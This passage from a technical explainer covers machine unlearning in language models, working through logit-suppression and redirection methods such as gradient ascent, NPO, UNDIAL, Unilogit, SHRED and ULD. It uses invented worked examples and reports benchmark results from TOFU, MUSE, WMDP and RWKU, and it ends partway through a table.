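# Unlearning in language models by suppressing or redirecting token logits

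## Tokens, logits and the aim of unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. In a large language model, that data may include a person's private details, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. One family of unlearning methods changes the logits, the scores that a model gives to every word it might write next. Some of these methods lower the score of the word that would reveal the content, without specifying a replacement. Others move that word's probability to a chosen replacement, such as a vaguer word or the start of "I don't know".

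### From a prefix to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix (the text so far), it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The model computes the probabilities, a sampling procedure picks one token, and that token is added to the prefix before the model computes the probabilities again. In one of the book's examples, the prefix asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a very likely next token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" becomes the most probable. Each place in a sequence where the model predicts a next token is called a position, so the answer "Charles Darwin" takes up two positions.

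Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In the last step, described in the textbook's chapter *Transformers*, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry, which gives one logit per entry. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126 layers, hidden states of 16,384 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it produces about 128,000 logits at every position.

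A logit can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_i / p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing.

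This example uses an invented author, Mara Velin, who was born in Lisbon, and a model whose training data included that fact. The prefix is "Mara Velin was born in". The numbers below are also invented, and the vocabulary has only five tokens to keep the arithmetic short.

| Next token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 6 | 403.4 | 82.6% |
| Porto | 4 | 54.6 | 11.2% |
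| the (beginning "the Portuguese capital") | 3 | 20.1 | 4.1% |
| Madrid | 2 | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| a (beginning "a place I do not know") | 1 | 2.7 | 0.6% |

The logit for "Lisbon" is 2 higher than the logit for "Porto", so "Lisbon" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. A program that always takes the most probable token will write "Lisbon" every time, while one that samples according to the probabilities will write "Porto" in about one answer out of nine. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Lisbon" would rise to 97.9%.

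The other four tokens lead to quite different sentences. "Porto" and "Madrid" are false, though Porto is in the right country. "The" can lead to "the Portuguese capital", which reveals Mara Velin's birthplace as surely as the city's name does. "A" begins an admission of ignorance. Because the five probabilities must add up to 100%, lowering the probability of "Lisbon" raises the combined probability of these four.

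### Why developers want to remove content

The usual motives for unlearning are privacy, copyright and safety. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people request the erasure of their personal data, and the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and doesn't want a chatbot to answer questions about them. They think unlearning has better prospects for such a person than for presidents and pop stars, who appear throughout the training data and whose lives are public anyway.

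Another reason for unlearning is safety. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers have found prompts that get around the refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose unlearning as a further safeguard, reasoning that a model without the hazardous knowledge has little to give an attacker even after its refusals fail.

The sure way to remove a document's influence is to delete the document and retrain the model from scratch. Hardly anyone can afford to do this on request for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), one of the first works on the problem, called it prohibitively expensive. Requests also arrive one at a time. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart when the law allows 30 days for each request,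 so the developer cannot wait and handle both in one training run.

Approximate methods take far less computing time. *GROM* (2026), which suppresses tokens by directly editing the weights of a few layers, needed 0.3 minutes on one H100 graphics processor to unlearn a test collection of news or books. The rival methods in the same comparison, which adjust the weights through repeated training steps, took between 18 and 62.5 minutes. To judge how well these methods unlearn, researchers need something to compare the results with.

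### The retrained model as the standard

The data whose influence a developer wants to remove is the forget set. The data on which the model should go on behaving as before is the retain set. A model trained from scratch without the forget set is the retrained model, and most researchers treat it as the standard: unlearning has succeeded if the altered model behaves like one that never saw the data. Ren and colleagues put this as a minimisation,

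$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model, $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions, and $p_u$ is the closest distribution that a given method can reach.

Under this standard, Lisbon's probability need not fall to zero. A model that had never read about Mara Velin would still have to predict some token after "was born in", and her name might well make Portuguese cities more likely. Not everyone accepts the retrained model as the target. Yao and colleagues explicitly set it aside for harmful text, where they want outputs as far from the unwanted ones as possible.

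TOFU is one of three benchmarks that recur in this literature, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the field's "de facto testbed". It consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. A model is fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) on all 200 authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

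MUSE tests unlearning on BBC News articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores a method on six criteria: whether the model still reproduces the text word for word, whether it still answers questions about the text, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data, how well the model performs on the retain set, how well the method works on larger forget sets, and how well it works over successive unlearning requests.

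WMDP is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. An unlearning method should lower the model's accuracy on these questions and leave its performance on general tests unchanged.

TOFU and MUSE avoid the need to repeat pretraining by adding the content to be forgotten afterward. The news articles in MUSE date from after August 2023, so they were not in the original training data of Llama 2 7B, the benchmark's starting model. According to *Unilogit* (2025), which tests its method on these articles, the model to be altered trains on 3,554 passages in the forget set and 3,555 in the retain set, while the retrained model trains only on the retain set. Retraining "from scratch" here means starting from the same pretrained model. This takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but it makes the comparison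 somewhat artificial, since the sensitive content in a deployed model has often been there since pretraining. WMDP tests for that kind of knowledge by measuring accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it has learned into the steps of making a weapon.

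Comparing two models' behaviour takes more than checking whether the right answer has disappeared. TOFU uses a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the right answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning may have inflated the exact wording it used, and a model can drop that wording and still favour the truth in other words. A rough version for Mara Velin, with Porto and Madrid as the wrong answers and Lisbon standing in for the paraphrase, gives $0.063 / 0.826$, or about 0.08, a strong lean towards the truth. Maini and colleagues then run a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model trained on the retain set alone. The result is a score called forget quality, on which 1.0 is the best possible. *Reversing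 the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 for its own method on the 1% split. On the larger splits, the methods it competed with shared far fewer words with the correct answers than the retrained model did, because most of what they produced was nonsense. A lower overlap with the truth was a sign of damage there.

The privacy score in MUSE is based on an attack that tries to tell the forget set from similar text the model never saw, using the probability the model gives each passage. The attack can succeed because a passage is still too probable, which means the method did too little, or because it is abnormally improbable, which means the method did too much. *GROM* reports a score of −3.80 for its own method on the news articles, where the retrained model has 0, and scores above 100 for two older methods. In Lee and colleagues' definition, large positive values mean too much unlearning.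 This is a problem for methods that push logits down, because a token pushed too far down is itself evidence of unlearning.

### Three choices

A method that works on logits must specify the positions where predictions change, the vocabulary entries to change there, and the tokens that receive the freed probability. It can change the model's weights through training or editing, or adjust the logits while the model generates text.

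The choice of positions matters because most tokens in a sensitive document carry no sensitive information. In "Mara Velin was born in Lisbon", predicting "was" after the name or "in" after "born" only requires ordinary English. A method that lowers the logit of every token in the sentence will therefore damage the model's grammar in other text. Some methods accept that damage and try to repair it with the retain set. Others first identify the tokens that carry the fact and target only those.

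At the position after "in", the obvious logit to lower is that of "Lisbon", the target token, which expresses the content to be forgotten. A cautious developer might add "Lisboa", the city's Portuguese name, and would then have to decide whether to block "the". Blocking it would prevent the model from writing "the Portuguese capital", but also "born in the winter of 1961" and many other harmless sentences. Lengthening the list of blocked tokens therefore leaves the model fewer ways to state the fact, but also restricts its ordinary language more.

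Suppression lowers a target token's logit without specifying where the freed probability should go. Yao and colleagues use it on harmful answers. They assume that the developer has examples of bad outputs but none of good ones, so they accept responses that are irrelevant or even unreadable. Redirection moves the probability to a chosen alternative, which can be a refusal ("I don't know"), a generic word in place of the specific one, or a deliberately incorrect answer, such as Madrid in the Mara Velin example. Ren and colleagues list refusals and incorrect answers as separate branches of the field.

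### A fact no longer stated and a fact no longer held

Suppose a developer leaves the model unchanged but adds a small program that subtracts 10 from the logit of "Lisbon" whenever the name Mara Velin appears in the prefix. The system will then almost never output "Lisbon" after "was born in". But the model still holds the fact, because its weights and hidden states are the same as before, and anyone who switches the program off restores the 82.6% probability of "Lisbon".

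When a method changes the weights, it is harder to tell from the model's outputs whether information is gone or could still be extracted. Maini and colleagues raise this problem for a model that declines every question about a person, since it might refuse in either case. They also warn that a method may change the answers only for phrasings close to those used in training.

Ren and colleagues divide the field into methods meant to eliminate the knowledge and methods meant only to keep it out of the output. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, add a level between the two, where a method weakens the internal trace of a fact without erasing it. They use "true forgetting" only for equivalence to a retrained model, and found no method that achieves it in any of the families they reviewed.

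Whether it is enough to change a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge depends on the reason for unlearning. Both surveys accept this for some purposes. Shankar and colleagues include copyright, because the legal exposure comes from the text that the model reproduces. The surveys disagree about hazardous knowledge, the most serious case. Shankar and colleagues hold that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence, while Ren and colleagues think that controlling the output may be enough and see a stronger need for forgetting in data protection law. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who has access to the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also keep a filter in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter or train them further.

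## Training a model to lower the logits of a forbidden answer

Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in a document. The simplest way to unlearn the document is gradient ascent, which reverses this process. It lowers the logits of the unwanted tokens, but it has no built-in stopping point and often ruins the model. Later methods either make smaller updates as the answer becomes less likely or train the model to match a specific distribution.

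### Gradient ascent

At each position, training measures the model's error with the cross-entropy loss. If $t$ is the token that the document contains at that position, the loss is $-\log p_t$, which is small when the model gives $t$ a high probability. Substituting the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term changes only with the target's own logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. Therefore

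$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

Ordinary training moves the logits in the direction that increases $\log p_t$. Gradient ascent on the loss moves them the opposite way. With step size $\eta$, the changes are

$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1 - p_t), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i$$

So the target's logit falls in proportion to $1 - p_t$, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's probability. The rises add up to the size of the fall.

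In the Mara Velin example, one step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Lisbon" by 0.17. It raises "Porto" by 0.11 and "Madrid" by only 0.015, because Porto was the likelier of the two. After eight such steps, with the probabilities recalculated each time, "Lisbon" falls to 0.4% and "Porto" rises to 96.6%. Even "the" drops from 4.1% to 2.2%, as every step widens Porto's lead over the other tokens.

This arithmetic assumes that training can move the five logits freely. But training changes the model's weights, which also produce the logits for every other prefix, so a real network follows the formula only loosely. For the same reason, lowering the logit for "Lisbon" after one author's name can disturb predictions in unrelated text. A later section covers measurements of where the probability goes in real models.

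The formula also shows why gradient ascent is hard to control. The push on the logit of "Lisbon" grows from 0.17 times the step size when its probability is 82.6% to 0.99 times the step size when its probability is 1%. The method therefore pushes hardest once the model has almost stopped giving the answer. The quantity it minimises, $\log p_t$, also has no lowest value. It falls from −6.9 at a probability of one in a thousand to −13.8 at one in a million.

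In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on TOFU with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and observed what they call catastrophic collapse. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors in the dataset, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. On the 5% and 10% splits, it never reached 0.05, the level they treat as evidence of meaningful forgetting. With further training, the model's performance on other questions also collapsed, and its answers turned into gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found that the right time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

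### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique for training chatbots on human preferences. That technique, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In unlearning there is a rejected answer but often no preferred one, so NPO drops the preferred half of the formula. For a prompt $x$ and an unwanted answer $y$, the loss is

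$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive number set by the developer. As the model stops giving the answer, $r$ and the loss both approach zero. The loss can't go below zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss can decrease without limit. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to this lower bound.

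The bound is only part of the explanation. Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and the first NPO step is identical to a gradient ascent step. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. When an answer falls to one hundredth of its original probability, its weight is 0.02 with $\beta = 1$ but still 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$. The weight can still become small at $\beta = 0.1$ because $r$ describes a whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, $r$ is $10^{-20}$ and the weight is 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

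Like gradient ascent, NPO has no stopping point. Its loss reaches zero only if the answer's probability does, which would take a logit of minus infinity. But the model drifts more slowly under NPO. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier trained on examples that barely overlap. The classifier's distance from its starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

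That was enough to make a large difference on TOFU. On the 5% split, only the NPO-based methods reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% split, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set did so while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With more weight on the retain set, this combination passed 0.05 even when the model had to forget 50% or 90% of the authors.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that training on the retain set improved forgetting as well as general performance, up to a point. They suspect that the retain set preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts. The altered model then answers much as a retrained model would, in well-formed sentences with the wrong names.

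NPO did worse on the news articles in MUSE. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, tracked how far the model's predictions were from those of the benchmark's reference models. Under NPO, the distance on the forget set hardly changed at first. The model then briefly began to unlearn but soon collapsed, though later than it did under gradient ascent.

### UNDIAL

Dong and colleagues blame the collapse on the lack of a target. Their method, UNDIAL, first decides what the model's probabilities should be and then trains the model to produce them. It does so in four steps:

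1. A frozen copy of the original model processes a passage from the forget set and produces logits $z$ at every position.
2. At each position, UNDIAL subtracts a number $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that the passage contains there. In symbols, the new logits are $z - \gamma e_t$, where $e_t$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the target's place and zeros everywhere else.
3. Softmax turns the edited logits into a distribution $q$.
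4. The model trains on the passage until its own distribution $p$ is close to $q$.

Training one model to imitate another's probabilities is called distillation, or self-distillation when, as here, the teacher is an edited version of the student. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, where $q_i$ are the teacher's probabilities and $p_i$ are the student's. Its derivative with respect to each logit is $p_i - q_i$, which is zero when the two distributions match. Training therefore lowers the logit of "Lisbon" only while the token's probability is above the teacher's, and raises it if the probability falls too low.

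The choice of $\gamma$ still matters. Subtracting $\gamma$ from a logit multiplies the token's odds, $p_t/(1 - p_t)$, by $e^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 3$, the target for "Lisbon" is 19.2%, down from 82.6%. But a strongly memorised token that starts at 99.9% gets a target of 98.0%, which would hardly change the output. With $\gamma = 10$, the two targets are 0.02% and 4.3%.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo, an older family of open models, with 15,000 passages that these models are known to have memorised. The table gives some results for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters. "Overlap" is the share of three-token sequences in the model's continuation that also appear in the memorised text. MAUVE compares generated text with human text, and higher scores are better. "Repetition" measures how much the output repeats itself.

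| Method | Overlap | MAUVE | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 passes over the data | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 passes | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 |
| NPO, 1 pass | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| NPO, 2 passes | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 |

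NPO and UNDIAL are about equally good at cutting memorisation roughly in half. Beyond that, a second pass of NPO destroys the quality of the text, while UNDIAL removes more of the memorised material and keeps a MAUVE score of 0.450. That is still a substantial loss, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 17 to 66. The damage barely showed on six multiple-choice tests, where the average score was 0.499, against 0.503 for the original model. Raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 30 changed little, as expected if most targets were already close to zero.

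Larger models kept more of their fluency. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, $\gamma = 10$ cut the overlap from 0.389 to 0.089 and lowered MAUVE only from 0.800 to 0.774. However, the memorised token was still the model's top prediction at 77% of the positions tested, down from 97%. Training had therefore not brought the model very close to its target distribution, in which few memorised tokens should come first. The 77% is not the share of the content that the model still remembers, because some of those tokens are ordinary words that any competent model would predict.

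Dong and colleagues report that UNDIAL balanced forgetting and general performance better than gradient ascent or NPO on the news articles in MUSE, and that it did so without the retain set. When four unlearning requests arrived one after another, UNDIAL's score on retained knowledge stayed above 0.4, while the scores of the gradient ascent and NPO variants dropped close to zero.

### Unilogit

A fixed $\gamma$ cuts too little where the model is very confident and may cut more than necessary elsewhere. *Unilogit* replaces it with a rule: after the edit, the target token should have the probability it would get if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. For a vocabulary of size $|V|$, that is $1/|V|$. If $\tilde z_t$ is the edited logit and $S$ is the sum of $e^{z_i}$ over all the other tokens, the requirement is

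$$\frac{e^{\tilde z_t}}{e^{\tilde z_t} + S} = \frac{1}{|V|}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tilde z_t = \log \frac{S}{|V| - 1}$$

In the five-token example, $S$ is 84.8, so the logit of "Lisbon" drops from 6 to 3.05 and its probability to 20%. With a realistic vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the target probability would be 0.0008%. Rearranging the formula shows that Unilogit's edit is the same as UNDIAL's with a separate $\gamma$ for each position:

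$$\gamma = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} + \log(|V| - 1)$$

For a vocabulary of 128,000, this comes to 13.3 for a token at 82.6% and 18.7 for one at 99.9%.

The argument for the uniform value is that it represents complete uncertainty and that untrained models produce nearly uniform outputs. But the retrained model has been trained extensively and would give "Lisbon" much more than 0.0008%. The problem is worse for grammatical words. Unilogit applies the rule to every token in the passage, so "in" after "born" also gets a target of one in 128,000. Its paper lists treating all tokens equally as a limitation.

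Unilogit also measures the gap between the model and its target with the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, instead of the forward KL divergence usually used in distillation, $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$. The forward divergence weights each token by its probability under the target distribution $q$, while the reverse weights it by its probability under the model, $p$. The reverse divergence is therefore very large when the model keeps a high probability on a token that the target has almost ruled out. If the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 82.6% and the target gives it one in 128,000, the reverse divergence is about 9.3 and the forward divergence about 1.8.

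Unilogit also recomputes its targets from the current model at every training step, whereas UNDIAL computes them once from the original model. The reasoning is that if training is moving the model towards the retrained one, its latest outputs are a better guide than its first ones. The drawback is that any distribution that gives "Lisbon" a probability of $1/|V|$ matches its target perfectly, however much the probabilities of the other tokens have changed. When a retain set is available, Unilogit adds a loss term that keeps the model close to the original on that data.

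In tests on the news articles in MUSE, replacing any one of the three choices worsened the balance between forgetting and retention. The results still leave much room for improvement. The starting model, Llama 2 7B, scored 63.3 on questions about the articles to be forgotten, and the retrained model scored 33.9. The table compares the best versions of three methods, each with a retain term.

| Model | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
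|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Retrained model | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 58.1 | 53.0 |
| UNDIAL | 58.3 | 52.6 |
| Unilogit | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Unilogit forgot the most, but it closed only about 31% of the gap between the starting model and the retrained one, compared with 17% or 18% for the other two. Its privacy score on MUSE moved from −99.81 to −99.75, while the retrained model's score is 0, so an outsider could tell that the articles had been in the training data almost as easily as before.

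The changes were larger on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning what a model knows about famous people. Here the knowledge comes from pretraining, and the methods have no retain set. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Unilogit cut the score on the forgotten people from 68.4 to 20.4, while the score on related topics meant to be kept fell from 77.5 to 65.7. NPO cut the score on the forgotten people slightly further, to 19.3, but lowered the related-topic score to 60.0. UNDIAL got the score on the forgotten people no lower than 56.9. Gradient ascent came close to Unilogit's results at moderate levels of forgetting, which suggests that much of the newer methods' advantage appears when training goes further.

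On the 10% split of TOFU, Unilogit and NPO performed about equally, and neither came near the forget quality of 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues use as a threshold. They passed that threshold on the same split using NPO with a retain term, so the outcome evidently depends a good deal on tuning.

### Where the removed probability goes

UNDIAL and Unilogit edit a single logit at each position, and neither specifies a replacement for the target token. The softmax function settles the matter by itself. Suppose an edit removes the target completely by setting its logit to minus infinity, so that $e^{z_t}$ becomes zero. If the sum in the denominator of softmax was $Z$, it is now $Z - e^{z_t}$, which equals $Z(1 - p_t)$. For every other token $v$, the new probability is therefore

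$$q(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{Z(1 - p_t)} = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p_t}$$

The probability of every remaining token grows by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same: $q(u)/q(v) = p(u)/p(v)$. The same proof works for a set of removed tokens, with their combined probability in place of $p_t$. If the target token keeps a small probability $q_t$, as it does in UNDIAL and Unilogit, the common factor is $(1 - q_t)/(1 - p_t)$, and the ratios still don't change.

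The next table applies the formula to Mara Velin's birthplace. The last column removes both cities in the top-0.9 nucleus, which is the smallest group of most likely tokens with a combined probability of at least 90%. "Lisbon" alone has less than 90%, but adding "Porto" brings the total to 93.8%.

| Next token | Original | Without "Lisbon" | Without "Lisbon" and "Porto" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 82.6% | 0% | 0% |
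| Porto | 11.2% | 64.4% | 0% |
| the | 4.1% | 23.7% | 66.5% |
| Madrid | 1.5% | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| a | 0.6% | 3.2% | 9.0% |

These figures are calculated from invented numbers. They describe the distribution that a model would be trained to copy and don't measure any method's effect on a real model. Removing tokens doesn't change the relative probabilities of those that remain, so "Porto" is still 2.7 times as likely as "the" after "Lisbon" is removed. Removing "Lisbon" moves the model's second choice, the false answer "Porto", into first place. Removing the nucleus moves "the" into first place, and "the" can begin "the Portuguese capital". In both cases, "a", which begins the admission of ignorance, stays last.

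Gradient ascent is harsher still, since it raises the likelier alternatives faster. In the eight-step calculation "Porto" ended at 96.6%, compared with 64.4% here.

### SHRED

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, use removal directly. Like UNDIAL, SHRED trains a model on edited versions of its own original outputs, but it edits only some positions. It begins by recording the probability that the original model gives to each token of the forget text. By default it then selects the half of the positions where that probability is lowest, on the theory that names, dates and other specific facts are harder to predict than grammar. (How this rule compares with other ways of choosing positions is the subject of a later section.)

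At each selected position, the developer can remove the memorised token alone or together with the whole top-0.9 nucleus. Hu and colleagues recommend removing the whole nucleus when the model should also lose paraphrases of the content. At all other positions, the target is the original distribution. Those positions serve as a retain set because they train the model to predict ordinary language as it did before.

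To save memory, SHRED compares the model with its target only on the $K$ most likely tokens that remain after the removal. As printed, Hu and colleagues' formula restricts the student's logits to those $K$ tokens and renormalises before measuring the divergence. But the student starts out identical to the teacher, and removing a token doesn't change the ratios between the others. The student's restricted distribution would therefore match the target exactly before any training, so the loss would be zero and "Lisbon" would stay at 82.6%. Their experiments changed the models a great deal, so the actual code presumably keeps the removed tokens in the comparison somehow.

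In those experiments SHRED usually removed about as much knowledge as retraining did. On the news articles in MUSE, again with Llama 2 7B, the overlap between the model's continuations and the original text fell from 0.584 to 0.202, compared with 0.208 for the retrained model. The privacy score improved from −99.8 to −12.2, far better than Unilogit's. But knowledge of the retained articles fell from 0.552 to 0.389, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model. On RWKU, with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the score for knowledge the model was meant to forget fell from 80.1 to 27.7, and general ability fell from 63.5 to 56.5. SHRED did best on Hubble, a set of 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with known documents inserted into their data. For inserted facts about people and things, verbatim recall fell from 1.000 to 0.113, close to the retrained model's 0.119, with no loss on a general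 knowledge test.

On the TOFU benchmark, SHRED lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.055 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the overall utility score about the same. But that score combines several tests, and gains on questions about real authors and world facts made up for a loss elsewhere. The probability of correct answers about the authors the model was supposed to remember fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

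One of the facts to be forgotten was that the fictitious author Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. After unlearning with SHRED, the model gave the date as March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count this as the kind of invented answer that a retrained model also gives. Their retrained model did give a wrong date, in August 1971, but SHRED's answer still has the correct year.

They also tested how easily the forgotten answers come back, by training each altered model on 40 of the 400 forgotten question-answer pairs. The average probability of the correct answers rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO, and 0.05 for the retrained model, which had nothing to recover.

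SHRED lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only 3 to 5 percentage points unless the training was aggressive enough to damage the model's general knowledge. To find out why, Hu and colleagues compared the correct answers with the documents that the benchmark supplies for unlearning. Only 46% of the answers shared even one distinctive keyword with the documents. Of five such matches that they read closely, one involved the same knowledge and four were coincidences, such as "address" in a question about computer memory matching a passage about network addresses. From this they estimate that the documents cover the knowledge tested by 10% to 15% of the questions. Five examples are too few to make that estimate reliable, but no method in this family has a direct way to reach hazardous knowledge that the model learned from text outside the forget set, because each one works by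 lowering the logits of tokens that appear in that set.

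## Correcting the logits while the model generates

Training lowers the logit of "Lisbon" by changing weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and correct the logits each time the model chooses a token. The main model computes its usual logits, a rule or a smaller model supplies a correction, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. This can't damage the main model, but the developer has to run the correction for as long as the system is in use.

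### Token bans

The simplest correction sets the logits of listed tokens to minus infinity. If the list contains only "Lisbon", the probability of "Porto" rises to 64.4%, as in the earlier table. This method needs no training and takes almost no extra computation.

A permanent ban on "Lisbon" would also stop the model from naming the capital of Portugal, so the developer needs a rule for when to apply it. A rule that looks for the name Mara Velin would miss a question that identifies her only by the title of a novel. Ren and colleagues describe a more flexible version that searches the forget set for material related to the question and blocks answer tokens that match it in meaning. But the developer then has to keep the sensitive material to search it. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to methods that put forgotten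 examples in the prompt, since the developer has to maintain a growing list of the information that people wanted deleted.

Small language models can take the place of the list. Their logits indicate which tokens to lower at each position, and by how much.

### δ-unlearning

Huang and colleagues' own method, δ-unlearning, uses two copies of a small model. One copy stays frozen while the other learns to suppress the forget set. If $z$ stands for the main model's logits, $z^{u}$ for those of the unlearned copy and $z^{f}$ for those of the frozen copy, the corrected logits are

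$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{u} - z^{f})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the main model's probability for each token by $(p^{u}/p^{f})^{\alpha}$ and then rescales the results to add up to one. If unlearning made "Lisbon" 50 times less likely in the small model, the multiplier at $\alpha = 1$ is one fiftieth.

The two copies start out identical, so the correction is zero at first. Training changes only the unlearned copy, but the loss depends on the combined logits $z'$. Gradient ascent, for example, changes that copy until the combined system stops giving the answer it is meant to forget. From the main model, training needs only the logits, which the developer can compute once in advance. The method therefore works even if the developer can't access the main model's weights, provided that its owner reveals the full logits. Huang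 and colleagues note that commercial providers have begun to restrict access to full logits.

A 2024 test of δ-unlearning on TOFU used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a pair of 7-billion-parameter copies. For a fair comparison, each method was tuned until its answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the retrained model's did. With gradient ascent, δ-unlearning better preserved knowledge of real authors, which is only distantly related to the forgotten material. Overlap there fell from 85.2 to 75.0, compared with 52.3 when the large model was trained directly. δ-unlearning did worse on the more closely related fictitious authors that the system was supposed to remember, where overlap fell from 96.3 to 41.0, compared with 51.2 for direct training.

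The output depends heavily on the strength of the correction, $\alpha$. When asked for the genre of Hina Ameen, a fictitious author who writes about geology, the system still answered "geology" at $\alpha = 0.2$, switched to "mythology" at $\alpha = 1$, and produced gibberish at $\alpha = 5$.

### ULD

Since δ-unlearning trains its small copy with the usual unlearning losses, it can inherit their instability. Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), the method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, turns the task around. It trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and nothing else, and then subtracts the assistant's logits $z^{a}$:

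$$z' = z - \alpha z^{a}$$

The assistant trains in the ordinary way on the forget set and paraphrases of it, by raising the probability of each next token. Its target on the retain set is a uniform distribution, in which all the logits are equal. Subtracting equal logits leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged, so the main model should behave as before on other topics. Both training losses have a minimum, unlike the gradient ascent loss.

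Suppose that the assistant gives "Lisbon" a logit of 5 and every other token a logit of 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction works as follows:

| Next token | Main model's logit | Assistant's logit | Corrected logit | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3.1% |
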